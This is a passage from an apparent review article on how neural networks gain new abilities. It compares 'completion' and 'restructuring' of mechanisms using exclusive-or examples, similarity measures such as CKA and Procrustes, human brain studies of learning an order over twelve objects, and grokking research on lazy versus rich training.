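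Moving both u₁ and u₂ gives a score of 1, but only because this copies the whole hidden layer, which would give the same score for any two networks of the same shape. A recovery score is therefore informative only relative to the size of the part moved. Moving h₃, one of three hidden units, recovers the whole gain, while the restructured network requires moving both of its hidden units.

The recovery score can also be negative. Suppose a researcher adds u₁ and u₂ to the old network and leaves h₁ and h₂ connected. The network then outputs 0, 2, 2, 2, only one answer is right, and the score is −2. Disconnecting h₁ and h₂ raises the score to 1. We would expect this under replacement, where the new mechanism computes the whole answer and the old one interferes with it. A missing part instead depends on the old parts. Without h₁ and h₂, the unit h₃ produces only 0, 0, 0, −2.

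The zero scores for u₁ and u₂ are weaker evidence than they look. Replacing h₁ with u₁ changes the network's answer for input 11 from 2 to 1, halfway to the correct answer of 0. The score doesn't reflect this progress because it counts only exact answers. If a researcher measured the average size of the error instead, each unit alone would recover half of the gain. The units would then seem to contribute separately, whereas exact scoring makes them seem to work only as a pair. It would make sense to report both scores.

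Joint improvement can also produce a recovery score of 0. In the network with every output weight at 0.4 of its final value, raising only the weight of h₁ to full strength gives outputs that round to 0, 1, 0, 1. Half the answers are right, as before, so the score is 0. Comparing the units' roles distinguishes this case from restructuring. Under joint improvement, h₁ responds to 10 and 11 both before and after the gain, whereas under restructuring the unit that takes its place no longer responds to 11. A low recovery score therefore supports restructuring only if the parts have also changed what they respond to or how they relate to each other.

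### Differences that should not count

Some changes to a network's weights do not affect what it computes, and a good test should not count them as restructuring. The simplest is relabelling. Swapping units h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, changes only the order in which they are listed. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that this holds for any activation function.

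The same paper describes a second freedom, which applies to relu units but not to units with S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing any of the network's answers. Multiplying h₁'s incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten raises the distance between 00 and 11 from √2 to √101. This change is far bigger than the one h₃ caused, but it results only from rescaling. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), some relu networks have no freedoms beyond reordering and rescaling, but others can have additional, hidden ones.

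Duplicates can distort the scores more seriously. Suppose the completed network contains two copies of h₃, each with an output weight of −1. Removing one copy changes the answer to 11 from 0 to 1. This matches neither the new answer nor the old one, so the reversion score is only 3 out of 4. Moving one copy into the old network gives a recovery score of 0. Testing one unit at a time might therefore make this network look restructured, though it only gained the same part twice. An idle unit can also mislead, because if h₃ is present but has an output weight of zero, the distance between 00 and 11 is already √3 while the network still gets 11 wrong.

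Theiss and colleagues show that relabelling, rescaling or duplicating units, or adding idle ones, preserves a network's function, but that all of these changes except relabelling can alter its geometry. Their partial remedy is to choose an equivalent version of the network with the smallest sum of squared weights. This choice determines the geometry under certain conditions, which all six of their types of exclusive-or solution meet. When computing the two scores, a researcher should at least treat identical units as one part.

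Rotating the axes is a change in how a researcher describes the network. One can picture the hidden responses as points in a plane, with h₁ and h₂ as the axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

$$r_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sqrt{2}\, r_1$$

A rotation leaves the outputs and all the distances unchanged, so it cannot explain why √2 became √3 or 0. But ablation results depend on the axes. Removing r₂ has no effect and removing r₁ makes every nonzero answer wrong, whereas h₁ and h₂ each carry half of the sum. Two researchers using different axes could therefore disagree about which parts matter even if they agree about everything in the network. They can avoid this by defining a part by what it computes, such as "responds only when both inputs are 1", and then looking for it in whatever coordinates they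 use.

### How finely to divide the network

So far we have treated units as the parts, which makes the example a case of restructuring. If the parts are connections instead, the same change counts as completion. The unit u₁ differs from h₁ only in its weight from x₂, which has gone from 0 to −1, and the change from h₂ to u₂ is just as small. One could therefore say that all the old connections are still in place and that training has added two new ones. Removing the two new connections restores all four of the old answers, and moving them into the old network gives a recovery score of 1.

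If we divide the network this finely, no change counts as restructuring, because we can describe any change to a weight as the old weight plus an addition. Treating the whole hidden layer as one part rules out completion instead, since adding h₃ then only alters that part. The distinction is useful only at some level of division between these two.

Units are a good choice in this example because relu acts on the sum of everything that enters a unit, so connections into the same unit don't have separate effects. If x₁ and x₂ went through separate units, relu(x₁) + relu(−x₂) would give 1 on input 11, but relu(x₁ − x₂) gives 0. The new connection matters because it changes the response to x₁, which is a change in how existing parts relate to each other.

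Larger networks can be described in many more ways. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or and examined all its possible circuits. They found 85 that solved the task perfectly on their own, and each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they repeated the experiment on various logic tasks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. With so many valid descriptions, a researcher who chose the parts after seeing the results could probably make the same change look like either completion or restructuring.

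Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations as long as each helps predict or control the network. That may be enough for correcting an error, but it is less satisfactory here because two descriptions that predict equally well can differ on whether the old parts kept their roles. Researchers should therefore decide what counts as a part before computing either score, and repeat the analysis with finer and coarser divisions to see whether the result holds.

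Researchers who study language models often use features as the parts. They can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and the features depend on that length. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three when the list was made longer. One responded to letters, another to digits and another to encoded text.

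A new entry in the list can also change an old one. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature responds to female names until another feature specializes in the name "Lily", after which the general feature responds to every female name except that one. If researchers made separate lists for the checkpoints before and after a jump in ability, the general feature could seem to have changed roles even if the network still represented names the same way. Using one list for both checkpoints avoids this problem, but the list should come from the activations of both, because a list made from the earlier checkpoint alone could lack the feature that training added.

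## Changes in the geometry of features

The exclusive-or networks have only six distances between hidden responses, so a reader can check each one. A thousand inputs give nearly half a million distances. To compare two checkpoints, researchers therefore usually reduce them to a single score, and the choice of score can determine whether a change looks like restructuring.

### Scores for comparing two sets of responses

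A dissimilarity matrix is a table with a row and a column for every input, and each entry is the distance between the network's responses to two inputs. A similarity matrix has the same layout, but each entry is the inner product of the two responses, which is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. Two tables for the same inputs have the same size no matter how many neurons or units produced them, so neuroscientists use them to compare brain areas, species, and brains with artificial networks.

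A common way to compare two similarity matrices is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. Let X contain the earlier network's responses, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y contain the later network's responses to the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

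$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a more intuitive reading. If one treats the two centered similarity matrices as two long arrows, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from 0 to 1.

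Stretching a single direction changes CKA, but rotating or reflecting all the responses together, reordering the units, or multiplying every response by the same number does not. Older measures based on canonical correlation don't change under stretching or any other invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that this is too permissive by proving that any such measure gives the same result for all layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that the responses to different inputs are linearly independent.

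Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. If both sets are centered and scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1, the remaining distance is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F^2$$

where Q can be any rotation or reflection, and the narrower layer gets extra columns of zeros. A value of 0 means that the two sets have the same shape, and the maximum is 2. Like CKA, this measure disregards position, rotation and overall size.

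The table applies both measures to the exclusive-or networks, comparing each changed network with the old one.

| Change to the old network | Inputs with a new answer | CKA | Procrustes d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of h₁ ten times larger, output weight ten times smaller | none | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| h₃ added | 11 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| h₃ added, with responses ten times larger and output weight ten times smaller | 11 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
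| h₁ and h₂ changed into u₁ and u₂ | 11 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In the simplest comparison, both measures correctly show that adding h₃ changes the geometry less than restructuring does. The third network computes exactly the same function as the second, yet by CKA it is further from the old network than the restructured one is. Procrustes still gives the correct order, but by a smaller margin. If h₃'s responses are instead made ten times smaller and its output weight ten times larger, CKA rounds to 1.00 and barely reflects the new part.

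### Large changes that leave the function alone

Changes in the weights are even weaker evidence of restructuring than changes in these scores. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no relu or similar function, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

If Q is a rotation, it can change every weight and every hidden activation without affecting the output or any of the distances. If Q also stretches some directions, the distances change too, but the output stays the same. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solved a task about the position of items in a hierarchy while the hidden responses to the items formed the shape of an elephant.

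The rotation is harmless only because the second layer's weights undo it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes experiments that feed one network's activations into the later layers of another through a fitted connection. Rotating a connection that has the best possible CKA doesn't change its score, but most of the rotated versions are useless to the later layers. Some connections that work well have a much lower CKA. The score therefore doesn't show whether the later layers could use the activations.

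Relu units allow fewer such transformations, but the remaining ones can be enough to make one solution look like another. Theiss and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or and obtained two families of solutions. Similarity matrices from different families are nearly uncorrelated. They took a solution from one family, added a unit with an output weight of zero, duplicated that unit and rescaled both copies. The network's similarity matrix moved toward that of the other family, while its outputs stayed the same. This is possible because a similarity matrix sums a contribution from every unit, whether or not the output depends on that unit.

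CKA also has weaknesses of its own. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that compared a set of responses with a copy that was identical except that the response to one input had been moved. That change brought CKA down to almost zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. The same researchers could also set the CKA between layers to values chosen in advance, with little effect on the networks' behavior. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), training that penalized high CKA between language models produced models with low CKA between them but very similar predictions.

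CKA often overstates the similarity between two layers when they have many units and the researcher uses few inputs. Even if both layers respond at random, each input is then about equally far from every other input in each layer, so the two similarity matrices look alike and CKA approaches 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a version of CKA that corrects for this bias.

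Procrustes alignment may be the safer choice. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether larger differences in geometry, as scored by several measures, went with larger differences in behavior, and Procrustes did well on most of the tests. But rescaled and idle units affect its score too, as the table shows, so it seems better to remove these differences before computing any score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks with exactly the same function and essential features can still have a low CKA, and that removing rescaling, duplicates and redundant features makes the score perfect.

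### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that training adds a part whose responses lie in a new direction, at right angles to all the old ones. If δ is the difference between two inputs in that direction, the distance between them becomes

$$D_{\text{after}}^2 = D_{\text{before}}^2 + \delta^2$$

In its simplest form, completion adds a new direction and leaves the old ones unchanged, so no distance between inputs can shrink, and ignoring the new direction recovers the old distances. Restructuring changes the distances within the old directions, so it can also bring inputs closer together, as it did with 00 and 11 in the exclusive-or example. If the responses may also have grown or shrunk overall, a researcher has to compare ratios of distances instead.

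Changing the old distances may impair what the network learned before. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one task, then a second, and then return to the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks learned the second one faster but did worse on the first afterwards. The networks did worse because they reused their old representations for the new task and overwrote what they had learned. Testing the old ability again therefore helps check whether the old geometry survived, although changes in the readout could also cause a loss.

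### Twelve objects in one order

Nelli and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2023) tested the two predictions against each other in the human brain. They asked 34 people to learn which of twelve unfamiliar objects were more "brispy", a made-up quality. The six most brispy objects, ranked 1 to 6, formed one set, and those ranked 7 to 12 formed the other. Within each set, people compared neighbors in the ranking and got feedback after each choice, but they never compared objects from different sets.

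People then lay in a brain scanner and saw the objects one at a time. They judged, without feedback, whether each was more or less brispy than the one before. They were good at comparing two objects from the same set that they had never seen together. When the two objects came from different sets, people tended to go by each object's position within its own set. For example, they usually judged object 7, the first of its set, to be more brispy than object 2.

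The scanner measured blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. Nelli and colleagues focused on two regions involved in comparing numbers, in the posterior parietal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. For each pair of objects, they computed how much the activity patterns differed, which gave a dissimilarity matrix for each person. In both regions, the patterns for the two sets of objects lay along overlapping lines, with objects of equal rank close together. The hidden responses of a small network trained on the same comparisons were arranged in the same way.

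In the next 20 trials, which took about two minutes, people learned that object 7 was less brispy than object 6. This single fact puts all twelve objects in one order, because everything in the first set must rank above everything in the second. People then took the scanner test again.

The brain could have accommodated the new order in two ways. In a hierarchical code, the two lines keep their shape but move apart along a new dimension that represents which set an object belongs to. In an elongated code, the brain rearranges the objects on a single line from 1 to 12. The difference is clearest for objects 6 and 7, which started out five steps apart, at opposite ends of the overlapping lines. A hierarchical code would leave them at least that far apart, whereas an elongated code would make them neighbors.

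The elongated code fitted the activity better in both regions, and Nelli and colleagues found no sign of a separate dimension for the sets. Their comparison also allowed for traces of the old arrangement, and some remained in the parietal region. The trace in the prefrontal region was no longer statistically significant, but it was close (p = 0.06), so the old arrangement may have persisted there too.

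The less accurate half of the participants on Nelli and colleagues' second test still judged most pairs as if the two sets were separate. They had learned the linking fact, since they answered correctly in 86% of the relevant choices about objects 6 and 7, but they treated it as an exception. Durso and colleagues saw something similar in the people they had told the answer to the bartender puzzle.

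People whose brain activity had moved further toward the single line also gave answers that fitted the single order better. The correlation was 0.49 in the parietal region, 0.40 in the prefrontal region, and not significant in the visual cortex. This makes it less likely that the new geometry was a side effect of seeing the objects again. But a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between people and doesn't show that the geometry caused the answers.

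A more recent experiment supports the link between geometry and individual judgments. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, taught people eight comparisons among eight pictures and then tested them on all 28 pairs. Of the 77 people in the behavioral study, 64 arrived at a ranking that was wrong but self-consistent. In a separate group, recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed frontal and parietal patterns that matched each person's own ranking better than other people's. Everyone had learned the same comparisons, so the pictures alone can't explain these differences.

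### Two networks with the same final geometry

Nelli and colleagues' model was a neural network with 20 hidden units and a separate input for each object. Ordinary training reproduced the two overlapping lines but not the change that followed. Even after long training on objects 6 and 7, the network learned that pair as an exception. The other ten objects stayed where they were because each training step adjusts only the input weights of the two objects being compared.

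Nelli and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule. Their network also keeps a table of how certain it is about the relation between each pair of objects, and this certainty grows as its errors on the pair get smaller. When training changes the input weights of object k by Δwₖ, every other object j also moves:

$$\Delta w_j = A_{jk}\,\Delta w_k$$

Aⱼₖ is the certainty about objects j and k. Certainties are high within each set, so moving object 7 down the scale also moves objects 8 to 12 down, and moving object 6 up also moves objects 1 to 5 up. After 20 training steps on the linking pair, the twelve objects lie on one line.

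A number, γ, controls how quickly the certainties change. With γ near zero, the rule is the same as ordinary training. With γ near 0.1, the two sets join properly. With much larger values, objects 6 and 7 lose their ties to the rest of their sets before the line has formed. A γ of about 0.11 best matched the people who had combined the sets. Values of 0.002 and 0.87 matched the others about equally well, so we can't tell from their answers which of the two failures occurred, if either did. The model shows that a network can rearrange what it knows after very little training, but only with a mechanism that its designers added for this purpose.

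Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, obtained the same elongated line more simply. In their model, a single neuron estimates an object's rank by adding two inputs, one that identifies the object, a, and one that identifies its set, c:

$$r = w \cdot a + w_c \cdot c$$

The weights w_c change only when the model gets a comparison between the two sets wrong, and they change eight times as fast as the object weights. Because all the objects in a set share the same c, each adjustment moves the whole set. If the objects in each set start with ranks 1 to 6, adding 6 to each rank in the second set is enough to produce ranks 1 to 12. Two presentations of the linking pair were enough.

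This result makes an elongated line weaker evidence of restructuring. In the model by Nelli and colleagues, training changes the weights of all twelve objects. In the model by Yang and Maass, most of the change comes from an input that played no part in learning the two short orders, while the object weights stay nearly the same. This is close to completion if we count connections as parts. Objects 6 and 7 still move closer together, because the new input's contribution lies along the old line. The prediction that completion cannot shrink a distance therefore holds only if the new part adds a direction at right angles to those already in use.

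An ablation would distinguish the two models. Removing the set input from Yang and Maass's network should make the two lines overlap again, much as removing h₃ restored the old exclusive-or answers. The other network has no comparable part to remove. Other mechanisms may produce the same outcome. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* presents a network that, when it learns the linking pair, recalls earlier objects into working memory and relearns their positions too.

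The lines in the brain data were also curved like a horseshoe, whereas both models produced straight ones. Yang and Maass attribute the difference to neurons that respond most strongly to particular ranks. When they added such neurons to their model, the same order appeared as a curve in a two-dimensional plot, so the curve is not evidence against a single ordering.

### Whether the answers depend on the geometry

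A change in distances shows that the responses moved, but the network may not use the change, as with idle units. A network can also give new answers while its learned geometry stays the same, by working them out from information in the input. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking objects, which were reading the answer from an ordered representation and reasoning through the known comparisons step by step.

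The two ways of comparing objects have opposite effects on how accuracy changes with distance in the ordering. When objects are represented along an ordered line, accuracy rises with distance because objects that are farther apart are easier to tell apart. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy falls because comparing distant objects takes more steps. Russin and colleagues found the first pattern for familiar orderings and the second for new comparisons shown alongside the question, both in 40 people and in networks they had trained. Interventions on the networks confirmed that answers about familiar orderings depend on the representational geometry, while answers based on new comparisons depend on a mechanism for attending selectively to parts of the input.

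This gives some reason to think that the people in the *Neuron* study used the single line. After the linking trials, their accuracy rose and their response times fell as distance increased from 1 to 12, apart from a dip near the boundary between the sets. If they had reasoned from object to object through the link, the most distant pairs should have been the hardest. The evidence is indirect because nobody intervened on their brains.

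### Drift and local stability

Responses can also change for reasons unrelated to a new ability. Neuroscientists call it representational drift when neurons' responses to familiar things change slowly while behavior stays the same. Braun and colleagues illustrate how this could happen in a network by letting the weights drift randomly among settings that all produce the same output. The hidden responses changed continuously. A researcher who compared two distant checkpoints from such a run would find a large change in geometry and might connect it with any gain in ability in between.

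Drift probably doesn't explain the brain data, because random movement is unlikely to put twelve objects in the order of their new ranks. Drift is a bigger problem when a researcher has only a falling similarity score and no prediction about which inputs should move where. The researcher can guard against it by measuring how much the score changes over an equally long stretch of training without a gain. This comparison is imperfect for grokking because, on Nanda's account, the general solution is already forming while test accuracy is flat.

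Some kinds of training allow less drift. In the linear networks Braun and colleagues analyzed, the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Solutions that tolerate random changes to the weights must also represent the task's structure, but those that only tolerate noisy inputs or do well on new examples can have almost any geometry. If larger networks behave similarly, a change in distances should therefore be more informative in a network whose training penalizes large weights.

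A real reorganization may leave most of the local arrangement intact, and a global score can hide this. Suppose the two overlapping lines, each with ranks 1 to 6, become one line with ranks 1 to 12. Distances within each set don't change, but the CKA between the old and new arrangements is only 0.24. If the lines instead keep their original ranks and move six units apart along a new dimension, CKA is 0.31. These scores are so close that CKA is almost no help in telling the two codes apart. But the distance between objects 6 and 7 falls from 5 to 1 in the first case and rises to 7.8 in the second.

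Another option is to count how many of each input's nearest neighbors stay the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can fall even if all the distances keep the same order from shortest to longest. Neighbor counts don't change in that case because they depend only on the order. They would also show that objects 2 and 3 remained neighbors when the lines joined, but they are a poor measure of how far the two sets had moved.

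Researchers can also track a single relation that matters for the task. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured whether a network represents the difference between a square and a circle in the same way for red and blue shapes. They subtracted the average response to red circles from the average response to red squares, did the same for blue, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A value of 1 means the directions are parallel. In an image network, the cosine rose and fell during ordinary training and leveled off well below 1. So even with a measure this specific, researchers need a baseline from the rest of the run before they can count a change near a jump in ability as evidence of restructuring.

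## Whether the representation or only the readout changed

A network's responses can move without any gain in ability, and a network can also improve while its responses stay exactly where they were. To separate the two kinds of change, researchers write the network as

$$f(x) = W\varphi(x)$$

The encoder φ is everything up to the last hidden layer. It turns an input x into a list of activations, called the representation. The readout W is the final layer of weights, which turns the representation into an answer. If performance jumps while φ stays the same, the necessary features were already in the representation and only the way the readout used them changed.

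Suppose the exclusive-or network already contains h₃, but with an output weight of 0, so it outputs 0, 1, 1, 2. Changing that weight to −2 corrects the last output without changing any distance between hidden responses. This is a clear case of completion, because h₁ and h₂ keep their roles and the network gains the one connection it lacked. However, joint improvement can also change only the readout, as it did when all the output weights grew together.

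A model with no encoder can improve late in training, as linear regression did in the experiments by Miller and colleagues. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analyzed a model that separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, using weights w and a constant b called the bias. The best boundary in their setting passes through the origin, and the model's boundary misses it by a distance of |b|/‖w‖. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary have nearly all the influence on it. If most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary away from the origin. The bias then settles while the weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the boundary slowly moves back toward the origin. Halving the remaining distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from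 a thousand to about a million. The inputs never change and training adds no part, so this late gain is neither restructuring nor completion.

### Lazy and rich training

In networks with hidden layers, the features can change too. Researchers call training lazy if the features stay nearly fixed and rich if they change to suit the task. One way to make training lazy is to multiply the network's output by a large number α. For example, a network with one hidden unit and an input of 1 has output α(uv − 1), where the encoder weight u and the readout weight v both start at 1. With α = 1, raising the output from 0 to 1 requires doubling uv, so each weight grows by 41%. With α = 100, the same increase requires uv to reach only 1.01, so each weight grows by 0.5% and the hidden unit's response hardly changes.

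Both weights moved equally in this example, so lazy training does not mean that only the readout learns. It means that the effect of each weight on the output stays about the same, which makes the network behave like a linear model in its weights:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f gives how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. A lazy network can only recombine these initial effects.

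Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it starts out lazy and becomes rich later. It first fits the training examples as well as it can with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and then learns better ones. Their simplest example has an input of D numbers and a target that depends on only one direction β in the input:

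$$y(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

The hidden units start with weights in random directions, and their readout weights are fixed at 1. At first the network uses linear functions of the input, which its initial features make easy. These improve the fit to the training examples but raise the test loss, because the target has no linear part. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the units' weights begin to turn toward β and their linear contributions cancel out, so the test loss falls.

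Delayed generalization also depends on the amount of data. For this task, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples and a network that learns features needs on the order of D, so the delay can occur between those amounts. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by raising α and removed it by lowering α, both on this task and in a small transformer (the type of network used in current language models) trained on modular addition. In their simplest example, the network also grokked while the overall size of its weights was increasing, which is evidence against explanations that require the weights to shrink.

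This example comes close to restructuring as defined here, because training adds no units and the existing ones turn toward a new direction. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) similarly describes the rich phase as a "significant reorganization of the network's learned features". *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the two-phase account with a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then moves slowly toward the rich one. The change from one phase to the other can be gradual, so its timing needs separate evidence.

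### Measuring the encoder separately

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, set out to find when the representation improves. They used three tasks:

- Modular addition: adding two numbers modulo 113.
- Permutation composition: finding the result of one rearrangement of five objects followed by another.
- Sparse parity: finding whether the product of three particular entries in a list of forty is 1 or −1, where every entry is 1 or −1 and the network has to discover which three matter.

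For each task they trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, with three random starting points each.

The researchers' main measure, critical dimension, describes how easily a readout could tell the classes apart. All inputs with the same correct answer form a cloud of points in the representation. To compute the measure, they project these clouds into randomly chosen spaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still has an even chance of separating two clouds. A low value means that many different readouts would work, not just a carefully chosen one.

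For example, suppose two clouds of points lie in a plane, with centers two standard deviations to the left and right of a vertical boundary. This boundary classifies 98% of the points correctly, however tall the clouds are. After the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best cutoff on that line still gets 98% right if the clouds are a tenth as tall as they are wide, but only 58% if they are ten times as tall as wide. The best readout in the plane is equally accurate for both shapes, but critical dimension is lower for the flat clouds.

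The second measure uses a linear probe, a new readout that the researchers train on the frozen encoder with a strong penalty on large weights. If the probe does much better on test data than the network itself, the representation contains usable information that the network's own readout does not use.

The third measure, kernel-label alignment, uses CKA to compare the similarity matrix of the encoder's responses with a matrix of which pairs of inputs have the same correct answer. It is high when inputs with the same answer get similar responses. Under idealized conditions, it also indicates how quickly a new readout would begin to improve if the encoder were frozen. Chou and colleagues computed it separately for training and test inputs to see whether the readout was learning in a direction that favored the training examples.

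### What changed before the jump

Chou and colleagues counted grokking as starting once test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% in sparse parity, where guessing is right half the time. Critical dimension had been falling well before then. Depending on the task and network, about 20% to 80% of its total improvement on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before grokking started.

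The representation changed substantially but gradually, including while test accuracy was flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it stayed fixed and then suddenly reorganized. The 5% threshold makes this result more convincing because it excludes nearly all of the visible rise in accuracy. The weakest cases are still close to the strict lazy-to-rich account, since a 5% head start is small. The sparse-parity transformer also grokked clearly in only one of its three runs.

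The same percentages are evidence against the opposite explanation, that the representation was finished early and only the readout was missing. If that were true, nearly all of the improvement on test data should have come before grokking began, but at least half came afterward. Some of this later improvement may not have been needed for high test accuracy, because critical dimension kept falling after test accuracy was close to its maximum.

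Kernel-label alignment was higher on training inputs than on test inputs until grokking began. The gap was usually largest after the network fit its training examples but before test accuracy rose, and then it shrank. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but those runs differed from the grokking runs in several ways. For example, the comparison runs for the permutation perceptron used 75% of the possible pairs for training instead of 42%, and a much smaller output scale.

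Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout learns quickly and favors the training examples until the slower encoder catches up. Their evidence about the readout is indirect, because kernel-label alignment is calculated from the encoder's responses and the correct answers, not from the readout weights. A gap in alignment between training and test inputs therefore means that the encoder separated the training examples by answer better than the test examples, so the bias could lie in the representation as much as in the readout.

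Other recent work on grokking mostly agrees that the change is gradual. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) shows regular structure building up step by step in the activations of a transformer that groks division modulo 97. But *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that the dimensionality of representations and the distances between nearby responses change systematically close to the transition, and calls this a substantial reorganization. Both can be right, since critical dimension may fall steadily while another property of the same representation changes mostly near the transition.

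The way a representation is changing can also shift without any jump in performance. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict a changing signal through a narrow layer, and fitted its readout separately with a standard regression method. They measured how much better a three-number summary of that layer predicted its own next state than the network's individual units did. This advantage shrank and then grew, while the prediction error fell steadily.

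### Giving the encoder a head start

Measurements over time can't show that the representation causes the delay, so Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, changed what the encoder learned. While a small transformer learned addition modulo 97, an extra loss term pulled together the hidden responses to examples in the same group. Examples in a group shared the correct answer a + b in some runs and the difference a − b in others. In a third set of runs, the groups were random.

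When the groups were based on the correct answer, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 passes through the data. When they were based on the difference, 14 of 15 runs did, and when they were random, none of the 20 runs did. Addition and subtraction need the same periodic features of a and b but combine them differently. Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network takes to form the right structure, and that the features matter more than the particular grouping.

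The results with random groups are strong evidence that the content of the representation matters, but the results don't fully support Howe's conclusion about the delay. All ten runs without the extra term generalized, so even the correct grouping made generalization less reliable. The correct grouping shortened the typical delay by about 20% at its strongest setting but lengthened it at the two weaker ones. The random groups could only be learned by memorization, so they may have prevented generalization by pushing the encoder to memorize, rather than merely failing to help it generalize.

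### A late gain after early damage

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, by starting with unusually large weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in generalization by lowering the output scale, which fits their view that large initial weights make training lazy. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, similarly treats grokking as a special case of a network that starts badly, in the lazy regime.

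Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial weights six times their normal size. While test accuracy was low, the linear probe's accuracy fell and critical dimension rose, so training was making the representation worse rather than slowly improving it. The network's own readout also overfitted, with a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe had. Even after the late rise, test accuracy was only about 80%. When they used normal initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and these signs of damage disappeared.

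They call this grokking spurious. The late rise in test accuracy was real, but it was not evidence that the network had reorganized its features into a better solution. Much of the delay came from a poorly fitted readout on top of a representation that training had damaged. A researcher looking only at the accuracy curve could easily have put this run in the same category as modular addition.

### The same features without the delay

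*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked a task with networks that learned it steadily, varying only the size of the initial weights. If grokking required a special reorganization, the two kinds of network might end up with different features. One task was addition modulo 113. The other was to classify snapshots of the Ising model as ordered or disordered. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down.

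In both tasks, grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same features. For the magnets, every neuron in the final layer tracked the snapshot's energy, which depends on how many pairs of neighboring magnets point in opposite directions. For addition, most neurons specialized in a single frequency. A neuron carrying the two waves of one frequency has a score of ½. The average score was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones.

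The networks could still differ in how efficiently they encoded these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set growing shares of the smallest weights to zero and recorded test accuracy. If a is the average accuracy over all shares from none to all, their measure of compressibility is

$$c = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

so that averages of 0.8 and 0.9 give values of 5 and 10. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks were far more compressible than the grokked ones. The most extreme could lose 95% of their weights for a 5% drop in accuracy. But in those networks the single-frequency pattern was itself breaking down, so they are a poor example of the same features in a more efficient form. The advantage also disappeared when the network processed 200 examples at a time instead of 64, and it did not appear in the Ising task.

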